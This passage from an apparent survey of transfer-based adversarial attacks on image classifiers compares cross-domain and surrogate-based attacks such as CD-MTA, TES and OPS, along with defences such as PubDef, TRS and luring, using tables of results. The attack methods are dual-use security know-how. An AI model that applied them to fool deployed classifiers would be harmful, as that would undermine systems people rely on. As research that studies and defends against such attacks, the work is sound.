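| STL-10, 10 classes | 10 | 3.90 | 10.24 | 6.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| Aircraft, 100 classes | 1 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 21.11 |
| Cars, 196 classes | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 17.12 |
| Birds, 200 classes | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 10.68 |

On the street-number classifier, CD-MTA's 19.26% is about twice the rate expected if the classifier always gave the same answer, and CGNC's 9.87% is no better than that baseline. The results for aircraft, cars and birds are stronger evidence, because their rates of 10% to 21% are at least 20 times the baseline. Those rates are for SENet154 victims, which were the easiest to fool. With ResNet-50 victims, the rates were 13.37%, 8.87% and 9.07%.

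Even the best of these attacks fails about four times in five. CD-MTA shows that targeted transfer between unrelated datasets is possible, but it is still much harder than untargeted transfer.

### Victims fine-tuned from a public model

Many specialised classifiers are public ImageNet models fine-tuned on a small dataset. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows this and has the ImageNet data. Its method, TES, combines transfer with a limited number of soft-label queries.

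TES first trains a generator against an ImageNet surrogate. An encoder compresses the picture into a short code z, and a decoder D turns the code into a perturbation within the budget:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\tanh\big(D(z)\big)$$

If this first attempt fails on the victim, TES searches for a better code. At each step it tries pairs of opposite random changes, +ν and −ν, and asks the victim which one raises its loss more. Combining the answers gives an estimate of the best direction:

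$$g\propto\sum_{i}\nu_i\big[J_V(z+\nu_i)-J_V(z-\nu_i)\big]$$

The search uses the surrogate's gradient to favor some directions over others, so it needs fewer queries. But computing that gradient requires a label, and the surrogate doesn't have the victim's classes. TES therefore represents each of the victim's classes by the surrogate's average prediction for pictures of that class. For alarm clocks in paintings and other artworks, the average was 54% analogue clock, 14% stopwatch and 8% wall clock.

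The victims were VGG-16 networks fine-tuned on four parts of Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in different styles. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and at most 2,100 queries per picture. The success rate is the number of successful attacks on pictures that the victim had classified correctly, divided by the total number of test pictures, so it cannot exceed the victim's accuracy.

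| Victim's pictures | Highest possible (%) | Generator alone, VGG-16 surrogate (%) | Generator alone, ResNet-50 surrogate (%) | TES, VGG-16 surrogate (%) | TES, ResNet-50 surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.03 | 77.64 | 36.58 | 81.77 | 79.01 |
| Products | 90.65 | 85.59 | 43.02 | 89.30 | 87.05 |
| Art | 72.02 | 65.43 | 20.58 | 71.60 | 69.34 |
| Clip art | 76.17 | 16.04 | 8.25 | 48.80 | 45.36 |

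The columns for the generator alone separate the two gaps fairly well. With the VGG-16 surrogate, every victim had the same architecture and started from the surrogate's weights. The generator still fooled the victim on only 21% of the clip-art pictures that the victim had classified correctly, compared with 94% of the photographs. The difference in data must account for most of this drop.

Replacing the surrogate with a ResNet-50 reduced the figure from 94% to 44%. The ResNet-50 differs from the victim in starting weights as well as architecture, so the drop can't be attributed to architecture alone. A VGG-16 surrogate trained separately on ImageNet would show how much the starting weights matter.

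Querying the victim made up for most of what was lost by changing the surrogate. With the ResNet-50, TES needed an average of 227 to 301 queries for photographs, products and art, and 1,157 for clip art. Targeted attacks were much harder. The ResNet-50's generator alone succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while TES succeeded between 12.90% and 39.49% of the time.

Most of TES's efficiency comes from searching among short codes rather than pixel values. On the art pictures with the VGG-16 surrogate, a search over pixel values succeeded 51.85% of the time and averaged 989 queries, while TES succeeded 71.60% of the time and averaged 68. TREMBA, an earlier method that searches codes without the surrogate's gradient, had a 70.78% success rate and averaged 78 queries. The gradient helped more when the surrogate and victim had different architectures, reducing the average on art from 420 queries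 to 301.

### Domain adaptation or domain generalisation?

These attacks all deal with a change of domain. Strict domain adaptation, like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, however, needs data from the new domain, usually unlabelled. Domain generalisation prepares for an unknown domain without data from it, typically by making the training data more varied or by relying on features that most domains share.

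BIA, CDTA and FACL-Attack are domain generalisation methods, because they use nothing from the victim's domain except the image they attack. BIA's random normalisation and FACL-Attack's frequency randomisation are typical domain generalisation techniques, and Yang, Jeong and Yoon name the field as their inspiration. CD-MTA also trains without the victim's data, but it needs an example image when it attacks.

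The method of Inkawhich and colleagues fits neither description, because it learns about the victim from its answers and doesn't use data from the victim's domain to choose proxies. TES needs more than ordinary domain adaptation does, because the average predictions that guide its search come from labelled pictures in the victim's domain, although Zhang, Song and colleagues say they assume access only to the source data.

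### When the victim is a domain-adapted model

Domain adaptation itself appears in work on domain-adapted victims. *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhang, 2021) tested three kinds of victim. DAN reduces a statistical distance between the features of the two domains. DANN uses the domain classifier of Ganin and colleagues, and CDAN also gives that classifier the predicted class.

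The attacker has no labels for the new domain either, so the attack uses the model's own predictions instead. It raises the sum of the adaptation method's training loss and the cross-entropy with these predicted labels, using up to 40 gradient steps. The table gives average accuracy under a budget of 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) over six tasks from Office-31, a set of images of office objects in three domains.

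| Victim | No attack (%) | Direct attack (%) | Examples from DAN (%) | Examples from DANN (%) | Examples from CDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 81.88 | 41.17 | – | 47.55 | 47.27 |
| DANN | 84.07 | 34.83 | 38.80 | – | 35.17 |
| CDAN | 87.67 | 39.06 | 44.36 | 39.44 | – |

Transferred examples were nearly as effective as direct attacks, especially between DANN and CDAN, which are closely related. But the surrogate and victim had trained on the same data from both domains, so the experiment doesn't test how well attacks transfer when the training data differ.

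The direct attack is also too weak to serve as a benchmark, because a strong direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. In adapting from webcam pictures to Amazon product pictures, CDAN kept 32.72% accuracy under the direct attack but only 19.46% on examples transferred from DAN.

The experiments show that matching features across domains doesn't by itself protect a model against transferred adversarial examples. Zhang, Zhou and Zhang did not attack an otherwise identical model trained without adaptation, so we can't tell whether the matching makes a model easier or harder to fool.

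## How well the gains hold up under common tests and against robust victims

Zheng and colleagues found that RAP transferred less well than MI-FGSM, with average success rates of 25.4% and 30.1%. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their benchmark, where RAP reached 53.6% and MI-FGSM 38.3%. Both results may be correct, because the two studies used different victims, surrogates and perturbation budgets. Zheng and colleagues used five surrogates and a budget of 4/255, while Wang and colleagues used a single ResNet-50 and a budget of 16/255.

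### What else changes a success rate

The choice of test images also affects the scores. Ma and colleagues left out images that either model already misclassified, while Wang and colleagues counted every wrong label, including those the victim would have given without an attack. This matters most for Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained victim, on which even the weakest untargeted attacks score about 38% to 40%. That victim therefore probably misclassifies about 39% of the clean images. If so, MI-FGSM's score of 40.6% means the attack fooled the victim on only about 3% of the images that the victim would otherwise have classified correctly.

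A victim model's name doesn't fully identify it either, because the same architecture can have different weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer standard weights for ResNets are more robust than the old ones, and advise testers to use the newer ones. They also advise saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing, because an attacker would usually have to submit a file with whole-number pixel values.

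Changing the surrogate alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran Admix and VNI-FGSM against the same 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 victims. Admix blends a little of another image into the input when it computes gradients, and VNI-FGSM adjusts each gradient using gradients from nearby points. The table shows the victims' average error rates.

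| Surrogate | Admix (%) | VNI-FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 96.26 | 85.55 |
| A robust model | 25.84 | 29.82 |

Admix appears better when tested with ordinary surrogates but worse with this robust surrogate. Changing the surrogate also had a much larger effect (56 to 70 percentage points) than changing the attack (4 to 11 points).

### A common benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested about a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and usually a ResNet-50 surrogate. Eight of the 13 victims are ordinary networks, including the ResNet-50 itself. The other five are defences: an adversarially trained network, a network with randomised smoothing, and three systems that try to clean the image before classifying it.

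The next table compares some of the methods that change the surrogate, with plain MI-FGSM as a baseline. The convolutional column shows the average over VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, and the transformer column shows the average over four vision transformers.

| Method | Convolutional (%) | Transformers (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | All 13 victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
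| Dark surrogate | 88.1 | 45.4 | 45.0 | 58.3 |
| Model alignment | 90.6 | 59.2 | 44.1 | 66.1 |
| LLTA | 91.8 | 62.7 | 47.7 | 68.7 |
| AWT | 89.5 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 74.4 |
| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 70.8 | 86.4 |

Both distilled surrogates keep a large advantage over MI-FGSM on ordinary victims, so favourable tests do not fully explain their original gains. On the adversarially trained victim, however, they add only about 4 points.

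Three methods that don't imitate another model did better overall. LLTA randomly varies both the image and how gradients pass through the surrogate. AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack to make its loss smoother and flatter. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient points toward where images of the same class are more common in the data. Moving against that gradient should make an image less typical of its class for any accurate model, which may explain why DRA also works on the defences.

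High transfer doesn't require retraining the surrogate. OPS achieves the highest average in the benchmark, 91.2%, by computing gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. But Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing categories of attack, because an attacker can combine attacks from different categories. The benchmark also doesn't equalise computation, and an attack that averages many gradients at each step needs far more computation than MI-FGSM.

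Among untargeted generators, LTP had the highest average, 75.1%, followed by CDA (which the benchmark calls CDTP) at 69.6%. LTP attacks the surrogate's features and CDA attacks its class predictions, so this ranking agrees with most of the cross-dataset results. DSVA, which attacks features learned without labels, averaged 58.5%. It was the best generator against the standard ViT, at 56.3%, but scored 53.1% against Swin, where LTP scored 94.1%. On the adversarially trained victim, the highest generator score was 45.7%, only about 7 points above the victim's probable error rate on clean images.

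### The re-test of M3D

The benchmark also tests M3D against TTP, the generator that matches adversarial images to the distribution of real images from the target class. These are targeted success rates:

| Victim | TTP (%) | M3D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.8 | 89.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| ViT | 8.0 | 32.5 |
| Swin | 30.5 | 60.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All 13 victims | 29.9 | 46.8 |

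In Wang and colleagues' results, M3D leads on 12 of the 13 victims and ties on the adversarially trained one. They write that TTP does better on victims whose architecture resembles the surrogate's, but this is true only relative to TTP's own results on other architectures. TTP's success rate against ViT is about a ninth of its rate against VGG-16, while M3D's is more than a third.

In the re-test, M3D's success rate against VGG-16 is close to its original result for VGG-19. The re-test also includes vision transformers, which were missing from M3D's original ablation, and M3D still outperforms TTP against them. This is good evidence that M3D's advantage extends beyond the original tests, though the re-test doesn't show which part of M3D's training is responsible.

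M3D has the highest average of the targeted generators, but L2T averages more, at 56.6%. L2T learns which image transformations to apply and was originally an untargeted attack. It needs 300 optimisation steps per image, whereas a trained M3D generator needs one pass. Wu's self-distilled surrogate averages 42.2%, compared with 26.2% for an ordinary four-network ensemble.

### Stricter tests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the benchmark, argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the usual test can overstate transfer. An untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 may succeed because it damages the image, without exploiting a weakness the surrogate and victim share. They therefore repeated several attacks with smaller budgets and with target classes, using only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly.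 The table gives average success on a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 (%) | Untargeted, 4/255 (%) | Targeted, 16/255 (%) | Targeted, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

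Even the best attack loses four fifths of its success when the budget falls to 4/255, so most of the high success rates in the literature depend on a large budget. This doesn't show that the attacks work by damaging the image, because an attack that exploits a weakness the models share would also succeed less often with a smaller change. PGD could use the full 16/255, yet the victims still classified about 94% of its images correctly, so a large budget alone is not enough to cause errors. A useful control would add one image's perturbation to a different image, which would keep the distortion but remove most of its fit to the image.

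Another weakness of the targeted results is that the settings Wang, Zheng and colleagues list give the attacks 10 steps, while the benchmark allows 300. With the larger budget, AWT succeeded on only 13.6% of images and BFA on 27.0%, even on the surrogate. Some of the low transfer rates may therefore reflect unfinished attacks. Keeping only images that every model gets right could also lower the success rates, because such images are probably easier to classify than average.

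Changing the surrogate gives the strongest evidence that the usual test can mislead. PGD's average success rate was 6.2% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate but 78.5% with an adversarially trained Swin-B, higher than the 71.9% OPS achieved with the ResNet-50. A tester could easily credit an attack method with a gain that came from the surrogate. However, the 78.5% average includes an ordinary Swin-B victim, which has the same architecture as the surrogate and which PGD fooled 95.6% of the time. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B alone, OPS with the ResNet-50 averaged 74.2%, compared with 69.7% for PGD with the robust Swin-B.

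### Do robust models make better surrogates?

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates did somewhat more damage to ordinary victims than ordinary surrogates did. They attacked ImageNet models with MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the input image. Fenaux and colleagues, who mainly studied whether defenders should keep their defences secret, used nine attacks and found that robust surrogates did less damage to ordinary victims than ordinary surrogates did. The table gives the victims' average error rates. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the defended model with median robustness.

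| Study and data | Budget | Victims | No attack (%) | Ordinary surrogates (%) | Robust surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | Ordinary | 21.7 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | Robust | 35.7 | 51.9 | 86.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | Ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | Robust | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
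| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Robust | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust victims. Awad and colleagues saw this in all 32 combinations of surrogate and victim architecture.

The studies disagree about ordinary victims, but they tested very different robust models. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to withstand changes of only 2/255. Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models tested against changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The models in the first study are therefore probably only slightly robust by comparison.

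*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* examines why adversarial training with a small budget produces better surrogates than ordinary training, and attributes this to two opposing effects. As the training budget grows, the surrogate becomes smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients become less similar to the victim's, which hurts transfer. A surrogate could therefore improve with a small budget and get worse with a large one.

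The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, support this explanation. LGV first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues think may undo the surrogate's robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary victims to 95.48%, while none of the other eight attacks raised it above 33%.

Their other results fit this explanation less well. On ordinary CIFAR-10 victims, the least robust of their three defended surrogates had the lowest average attack success, although the explanation might lead one to expect the highest. However, a model can be the least robust because its defence failed, which is different from having had mild adversarial training.

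The attack budget may also explain part of the disagreement. Attacks from the robust Swin-B worked well against ordinary victims at a budget of 16/255, but PGD from a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. Changing the features that robust models rely on may require larger perturbations. Varying the training budget and the attack budget together across the same surrogates and victims would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

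Slightly robust surrogates aren't always the best choice. In Awad and colleagues' tests, attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for attacks made with a robust DenseNet-121. Ordinary surrogates also did better within the EfficientNet and ViT families. An attacker who knows an ordinary victim's family may do better with an ordinary surrogate from that family.

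### The missing correlation

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong direct attacks. They divided the ranking into ten groups, picked one model at random from each, and used it to attack all the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They concluded that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

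The two findings are compatible because Awad and colleagues compared ordinary surrogates with robust ones, while Fenaux and colleagues compared robust surrogates with each other, and only against robust victims. A surrogate might need some robustness to fool a robust victim but benefit little from additional robustness.

The test is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship, because only ten of the 68 ranked models served as surrogates. With ten points, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The ten models also used different defences, and presumably different architectures, which could hide an effect of robustness. And if transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases, the correlation can be close to zero even when robustness matters a great deal.

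Robust surrogates may help against robust victims because both are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues marked each pixel value as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the model's gradient, or as 0 if the gradient was very small, and compared the resulting maps between pairs of models. The cosine similarity was consistently positive between robust classifiers but close to zero between ordinary classifiers and between ordinary and robust ones. Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on images in which a robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background.

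But the similarity scores don't reliably predict attack success, because ordinary models can share many adversarial examples even though their maps hardly match. The fixed threshold also makes the maps depend on the size of a model's gradients. That size differs between robust and ordinary models but doesn't affect the direction of an attack.

### Victims that still resist

Adversarially trained victims remain the hardest to attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet and found that even the most advanced struggled against simple adversarially trained models. Defences that did well against AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better. Matching the surrogate's robustness to the victim's significantly affected transfer, as in the other studies.

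A robust surrogate only partly closes the gap. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer attacks between robust ImageNet classifiers of different architectures. With a budget of 4/255, PGD succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, and the more elaborate OPS 5.9%. Much of this resistance comes from the victims' own robustness, since even direct PGD attacks on them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. At 16/255, the transfer rates rose to 37.2% for PGD and 48.5% for OPS.

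Testers who use only ordinary surrogates can still underestimate the threat. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from ordinary surrogates raised the error rate of Fenaux and colleagues' robust victims by 4.61 points, while the best attack from a robust surrogate raised it by 17.19 points.

The gap between convolutional networks and transformers has narrowed more. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that transformers generally resisted transferred attacks better than convolutional networks, and that ConvNeXt models made the best surrogates. They suggested that attacks transfer poorly between architectures because the architectures' gradients differ. Later tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues agree with the ConvNeXt result. OPS fooled a ViT-B 65.0% of the time with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 92.8% of the time with a ConvNeXt-B.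 A more modern convolutional surrogate can therefore remove much of the gap, at least with a budget of 16/255. At 4/255, OPS with the ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-B only 8.2% of the time.

Architecture still affects transfer when the surrogate and victim are both robust. In Awad and colleagues' tests, a robust ViT-B kept 6.90% accuracy against adversarial examples from a small robust ViT, but 16.80% to 21.50% against those from robust convolutional networks.

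Targeted attacks on robust victims almost always fail. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every targeted attack except OPS succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against the adversarially trained network. OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time, more than twice its 19.7% rate against an ordinary VGG-16. No other attack shows this pattern, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it, so another team should repeat the test before anyone treats OPS as a solution to targeted transfer.

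## How defenders keep the gap wide

Adversarial training makes a victim harder to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Defenders can also limit what a surrogate learns from the victim, or make the surrogate's gradients a poor approximation of the victim's. These approaches work against different attackers. For example, a defence against distillation does nothing against a surrogate trained without querying the victim.

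### Limiting what a surrogate can learn

A service can return only the top class, cap the number of queries per user and monitor queries for unusual patterns. Returning only the top class blocks the method Jagielski and colleagues used to compute the victim's weights directly, which needs the victim's scores. It protects much less against ordinary distillation, since the best data-free methods lost less than four points of attack success with hard labels. A query cap would hinder methods that need 250,000 queries, but Contract And Conquer used fewer than 500 per picture.

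A service that must return probabilities can alter them so that they mislead a student. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, use a small network, the proxy, to stand in for the attacker's student. For each query and each class, they estimate how much the proxy's loss on held-out pictures would rise if the proxy learned to give that class slightly more probability. Call this estimate Δ. The service then returns

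$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p^{V}+\lambda\,\Delta\big)$$

so the classes that would most harm a student gain probability. With one fixed strength λ, this hurts the defender more than the attacker. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the student lost 5.9 points of accuracy and the victim lost 12.2, because the change often altered the victim's top class.

ADS-C therefore limits λ separately for each picture so that the top class never changes. Suppose the top class leads a rival by 3 units of log-probability, and each unit of λ reduces that lead by 10. To keep a lead of at least 0.05, the service can use a λ of at most (3 − 0.05)/10 = 0.295.

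| Dataset | Student's loss with ADS-C (points) | Victim's loss with ADS-C (points) | Victim's loss for the same effect without the limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.6 | 0 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.4 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.3 | 0 | 22.2 |

The defence doesn't affect users who need only the top class, but it gives everyone else deliberately wrong probabilities. It also doesn't hinder hard-label distillation. On CIFAR-100, the misled student was 17.1 points less accurate than one trained on the top classes alone, which implies that the hard-label student did almost as well as one trained on the true probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh measure the student's accuracy, not how well attacks transfer from it. Attacks can transfer even from an inaccurate surrogate, as in DaST, where a surrogate with 25% accuracy produced attacks that fooled the victim 60% of the time.

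Making the outputs less confident can help the attacker. When the CIFAR-100 service returned probabilities softened at temperature 4, the student became 4.7 points more accurate, presumably because the softened outputs revealed more about the similarities between classes. Tests may also overstate how well altering the outputs protects a model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites work on language models in which such defences were much less effective against students that adapted to them.

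A service that returns only labels can still make some of them wrong, but this directly lowers its accuracy. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested random changes to 10% of the victim's predictions, and the paper's own extraction method remained the most effective of those compared.

Detectors such as PRADA and SEAT inspect queries before the victim answers and classify the stream as ordinary use or extraction (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, 2026). Other defences alter suspicious inputs. These rely on the assumption that attackers often send data unlike the victim's normal inputs, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). That assumption is plausible for generated images, but Ullah and Khojasteh consider detection futile when the attacker has data similar to the victim's own.

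### Making the gradients disagree

*TRS* trains an ensemble of networks that should not share adversarial examples. An example that fools one member should then fail on the others, so the combined answer can stay correct. For each pair of members, with losses J₁ and J₂ and input gradients g₁ and g₂, training adds the penalty

$$\lambda_a\,\frac{|g_1\cdot g_2|}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}+\lambda_b\max_{\lVert \hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le r}\Big(\lVert\nabla J_1(\hat x)\rVert+\lVert\nabla J_2(\hat x)\rVert\Big)$$

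The first term pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. Without the absolute value, gradients that point in opposite directions would get the lowest penalty, and the members would contradict each other. The second term encourages smoothness by shrinking the gradients at the point within a distance r of each training picture where they are largest.

This training doesn't use the attacker's surrogate, so the ensemble's resistance to attacks made with that surrogate has to be tested. The researchers attacked ensembles of three small ResNets, using three ordinary ensembles as surrogates. They made 18 attempts per picture and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. GAL penalises similar gradients without the smoothness term, and DVERGE trains each member on features that mislead the others.

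| Ensemble | No attack (%) | Budget 0.01 (%) | Budget 0.03 (%) | Budget 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 74.6 | 39.1 | 11.3 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 83.3 | 49.8 | 14.4 |
| TRS | 86.7 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 45.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, TRS reduced the error rate from 100% to 34.2%, which includes the 13.3% of pictures it gets wrong without an attack. It also lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points, and each training epoch took nearly four times as long as with DVERGE.

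Dissimilar gradients seem to help against transferred examples even without smoothness, though less than the two together. GAL kept 39.1% accuracy against transferred examples, while the ordinary ensemble kept none. This qualifies the paper's argument that dissimilar gradients are not enough, which holds under direct attack, where the version of TRS without the smoothness term kept no accuracy.

Adversarial training was more effective than TRS in the same paper. At a budget of 0.03, an adversarially trained ensemble still correctly classified 93.9% of the pictures it had classified correctly without an attack, compared with roughly 76% for a TRS ensemble. Using both methods gave 94.9%. The combination helped far more on MNIST, where it raised the figure from 8.1% to 98.5% at a budget of 0.40, twice the training budget.

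### Luring attacks away from the protected model

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020), in *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, hide the protected model V and let users query a decoy. The decoy adds an extra network P in front of V, so its output for a picture x is V(P(x)). The decoy is meant to give the same labels as V on ordinary pictures but to have different weaknesses.

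Let k be V's top class for a picture, a be V's second choice and b be the decoy's second choice. With s for the decoy's raw scores, P learns to minimise

$$L=-\lambda\,(s_k-s_a)+\max(0,\;s_b-s_k)$$

The first term widens the decoy's margin between k and the class that V ranks second. The second term is meant to keep k as the decoy's top class. Bernhard and colleagues reason that the decoy and V must then rely on different features, so an attack on the decoy follows directions that affect V less. Training P requires no labelled data and leaves V unchanged.

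The table compares a luring decoy with an otherwise similar one trained to imitate V's probabilities. The attacks use the decoy's gradients and are the most damaging of several momentum-based methods designed for transfer. A defender who runs both V and the decoy can also flag pictures on which they disagree, and the last two columns count flagged pictures as successes for the defence.

| Dataset and budget | V correct, imitation (%) | V correct, luring (%) | Correct or flagged, imitation (%) | Correct or flagged, luring (%) |
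|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 | 41 | 81 | 45 | 87 |
| SVHN, 0.08 | 6 | 48 | 13 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 15 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 23 | 40 | 35 | 55 |

Luring improved V's accuracy in all of these settings and roughly doubled it in two, but V still misclassified 70% of the attacked inputs on CIFAR-10. When V was adversarially trained, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 85%, though adversarial training alone might account for much of that.

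V must stay completely hidden. The decoy contains V, so an attacker with the decoy's weights would also have V's. An attacker who could query V directly could attack it without the decoy.

Luring also affects only attacks computed on the decoy. V remains an ordinary classifier, so examples from a surrogate distilled from public models should fool it as often as before. Comparing V's answers with the decoy's might catch some of them. Bernhard and colleagues did not test surrogates distilled from the decoy. Such surrogates could be closer to V than the decoy is, because the decoy and V give mostly the same labels.

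### Making the victim harder to fool

Against a perfect copy, a defender can't rely on misaligned gradients and can reduce only the victim's own sensitivity. Adversarial training does this by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}J_V(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The maximum is taken over every change within the budget, including any that could be found using a surrogate. If no such change fools the victim on a given image, even an exact copy of the victim can't help the attacker. In practice, training only approximates the maximum with a few gradient steps, and robust models still have adversarial examples for many images.

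In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy each defence gives up. They attacked each one with 11 methods, using 24 public models, half of them robust, as surrogates. The "attacked" columns give the victim's accuracy under the most successful of these 264 combinations. The adversarially trained models were the most robust public models with PubDef's architecture.

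| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 attacked (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 attacked (%) | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

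Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by between 11 and 17.4 points. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained model classifies more images correctly overall than the standard model only if attackers have altered at least 32% of them. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 14%. This calculation treats all errors alike, but a defender may reasonably accept many ordinary errors to prevent one that an attacker chose.

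PubDef is much less demanding because it defends only against transfer attacks from public models. It trains the victim on adversarial examples computed in advance on three or four of these models, chosen to cover different training methods, such as ordinary and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained to withstand corrupted images reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while training on all 24 models instead of four added only about one point. Covering the different training methods mattered more than the number of models, as with DRAP's surrogates. On ImageNet, PubDef classifies more images correctly than an undefended model once attackers have altered about 3% of them.

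A close copy would remove most of this advantage. PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% under a direct attack with enough steps, and an exact copy would allow the same attack. Sitawarin and colleagues assume the attacker can't train a surrogate, and acknowledge that one trained privately, perhaps on the victim's own labels, could bypass the defence. PubDef therefore depends on query limits, whereas adversarial training still gives some protection when those limits fail. With 1,000 soft-label queries per image, Square Attack reduced PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell only to 67.3%. Adding random noise to queries to PubDef raised its accuracy under attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%.

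A defender could also train a classifier to reject altered pictures instead of labeling them. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added a class called NULL and trained the classifier to assign it a higher probability the more a picture had been changed. Such a classifier doesn't have to recover the right label from an altered picture, but it must avoid rejecting ordinary ones.

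### Should a defender reveal that a model is defended?

Robust surrogates work better against robust victims, so an attacker would like to know which kind of victim to expect. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each side chooses an ordinary or a defended model. The payoffs are the victim's average error rates under attack. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, they are:

| Surrogate | Ordinary victim (%) | Defended victim (%) |
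|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If defenders must announce which model they will use, their best choice is a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%.

If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of using the ordinary model. The attacker has no reason to prefer either surrogate when

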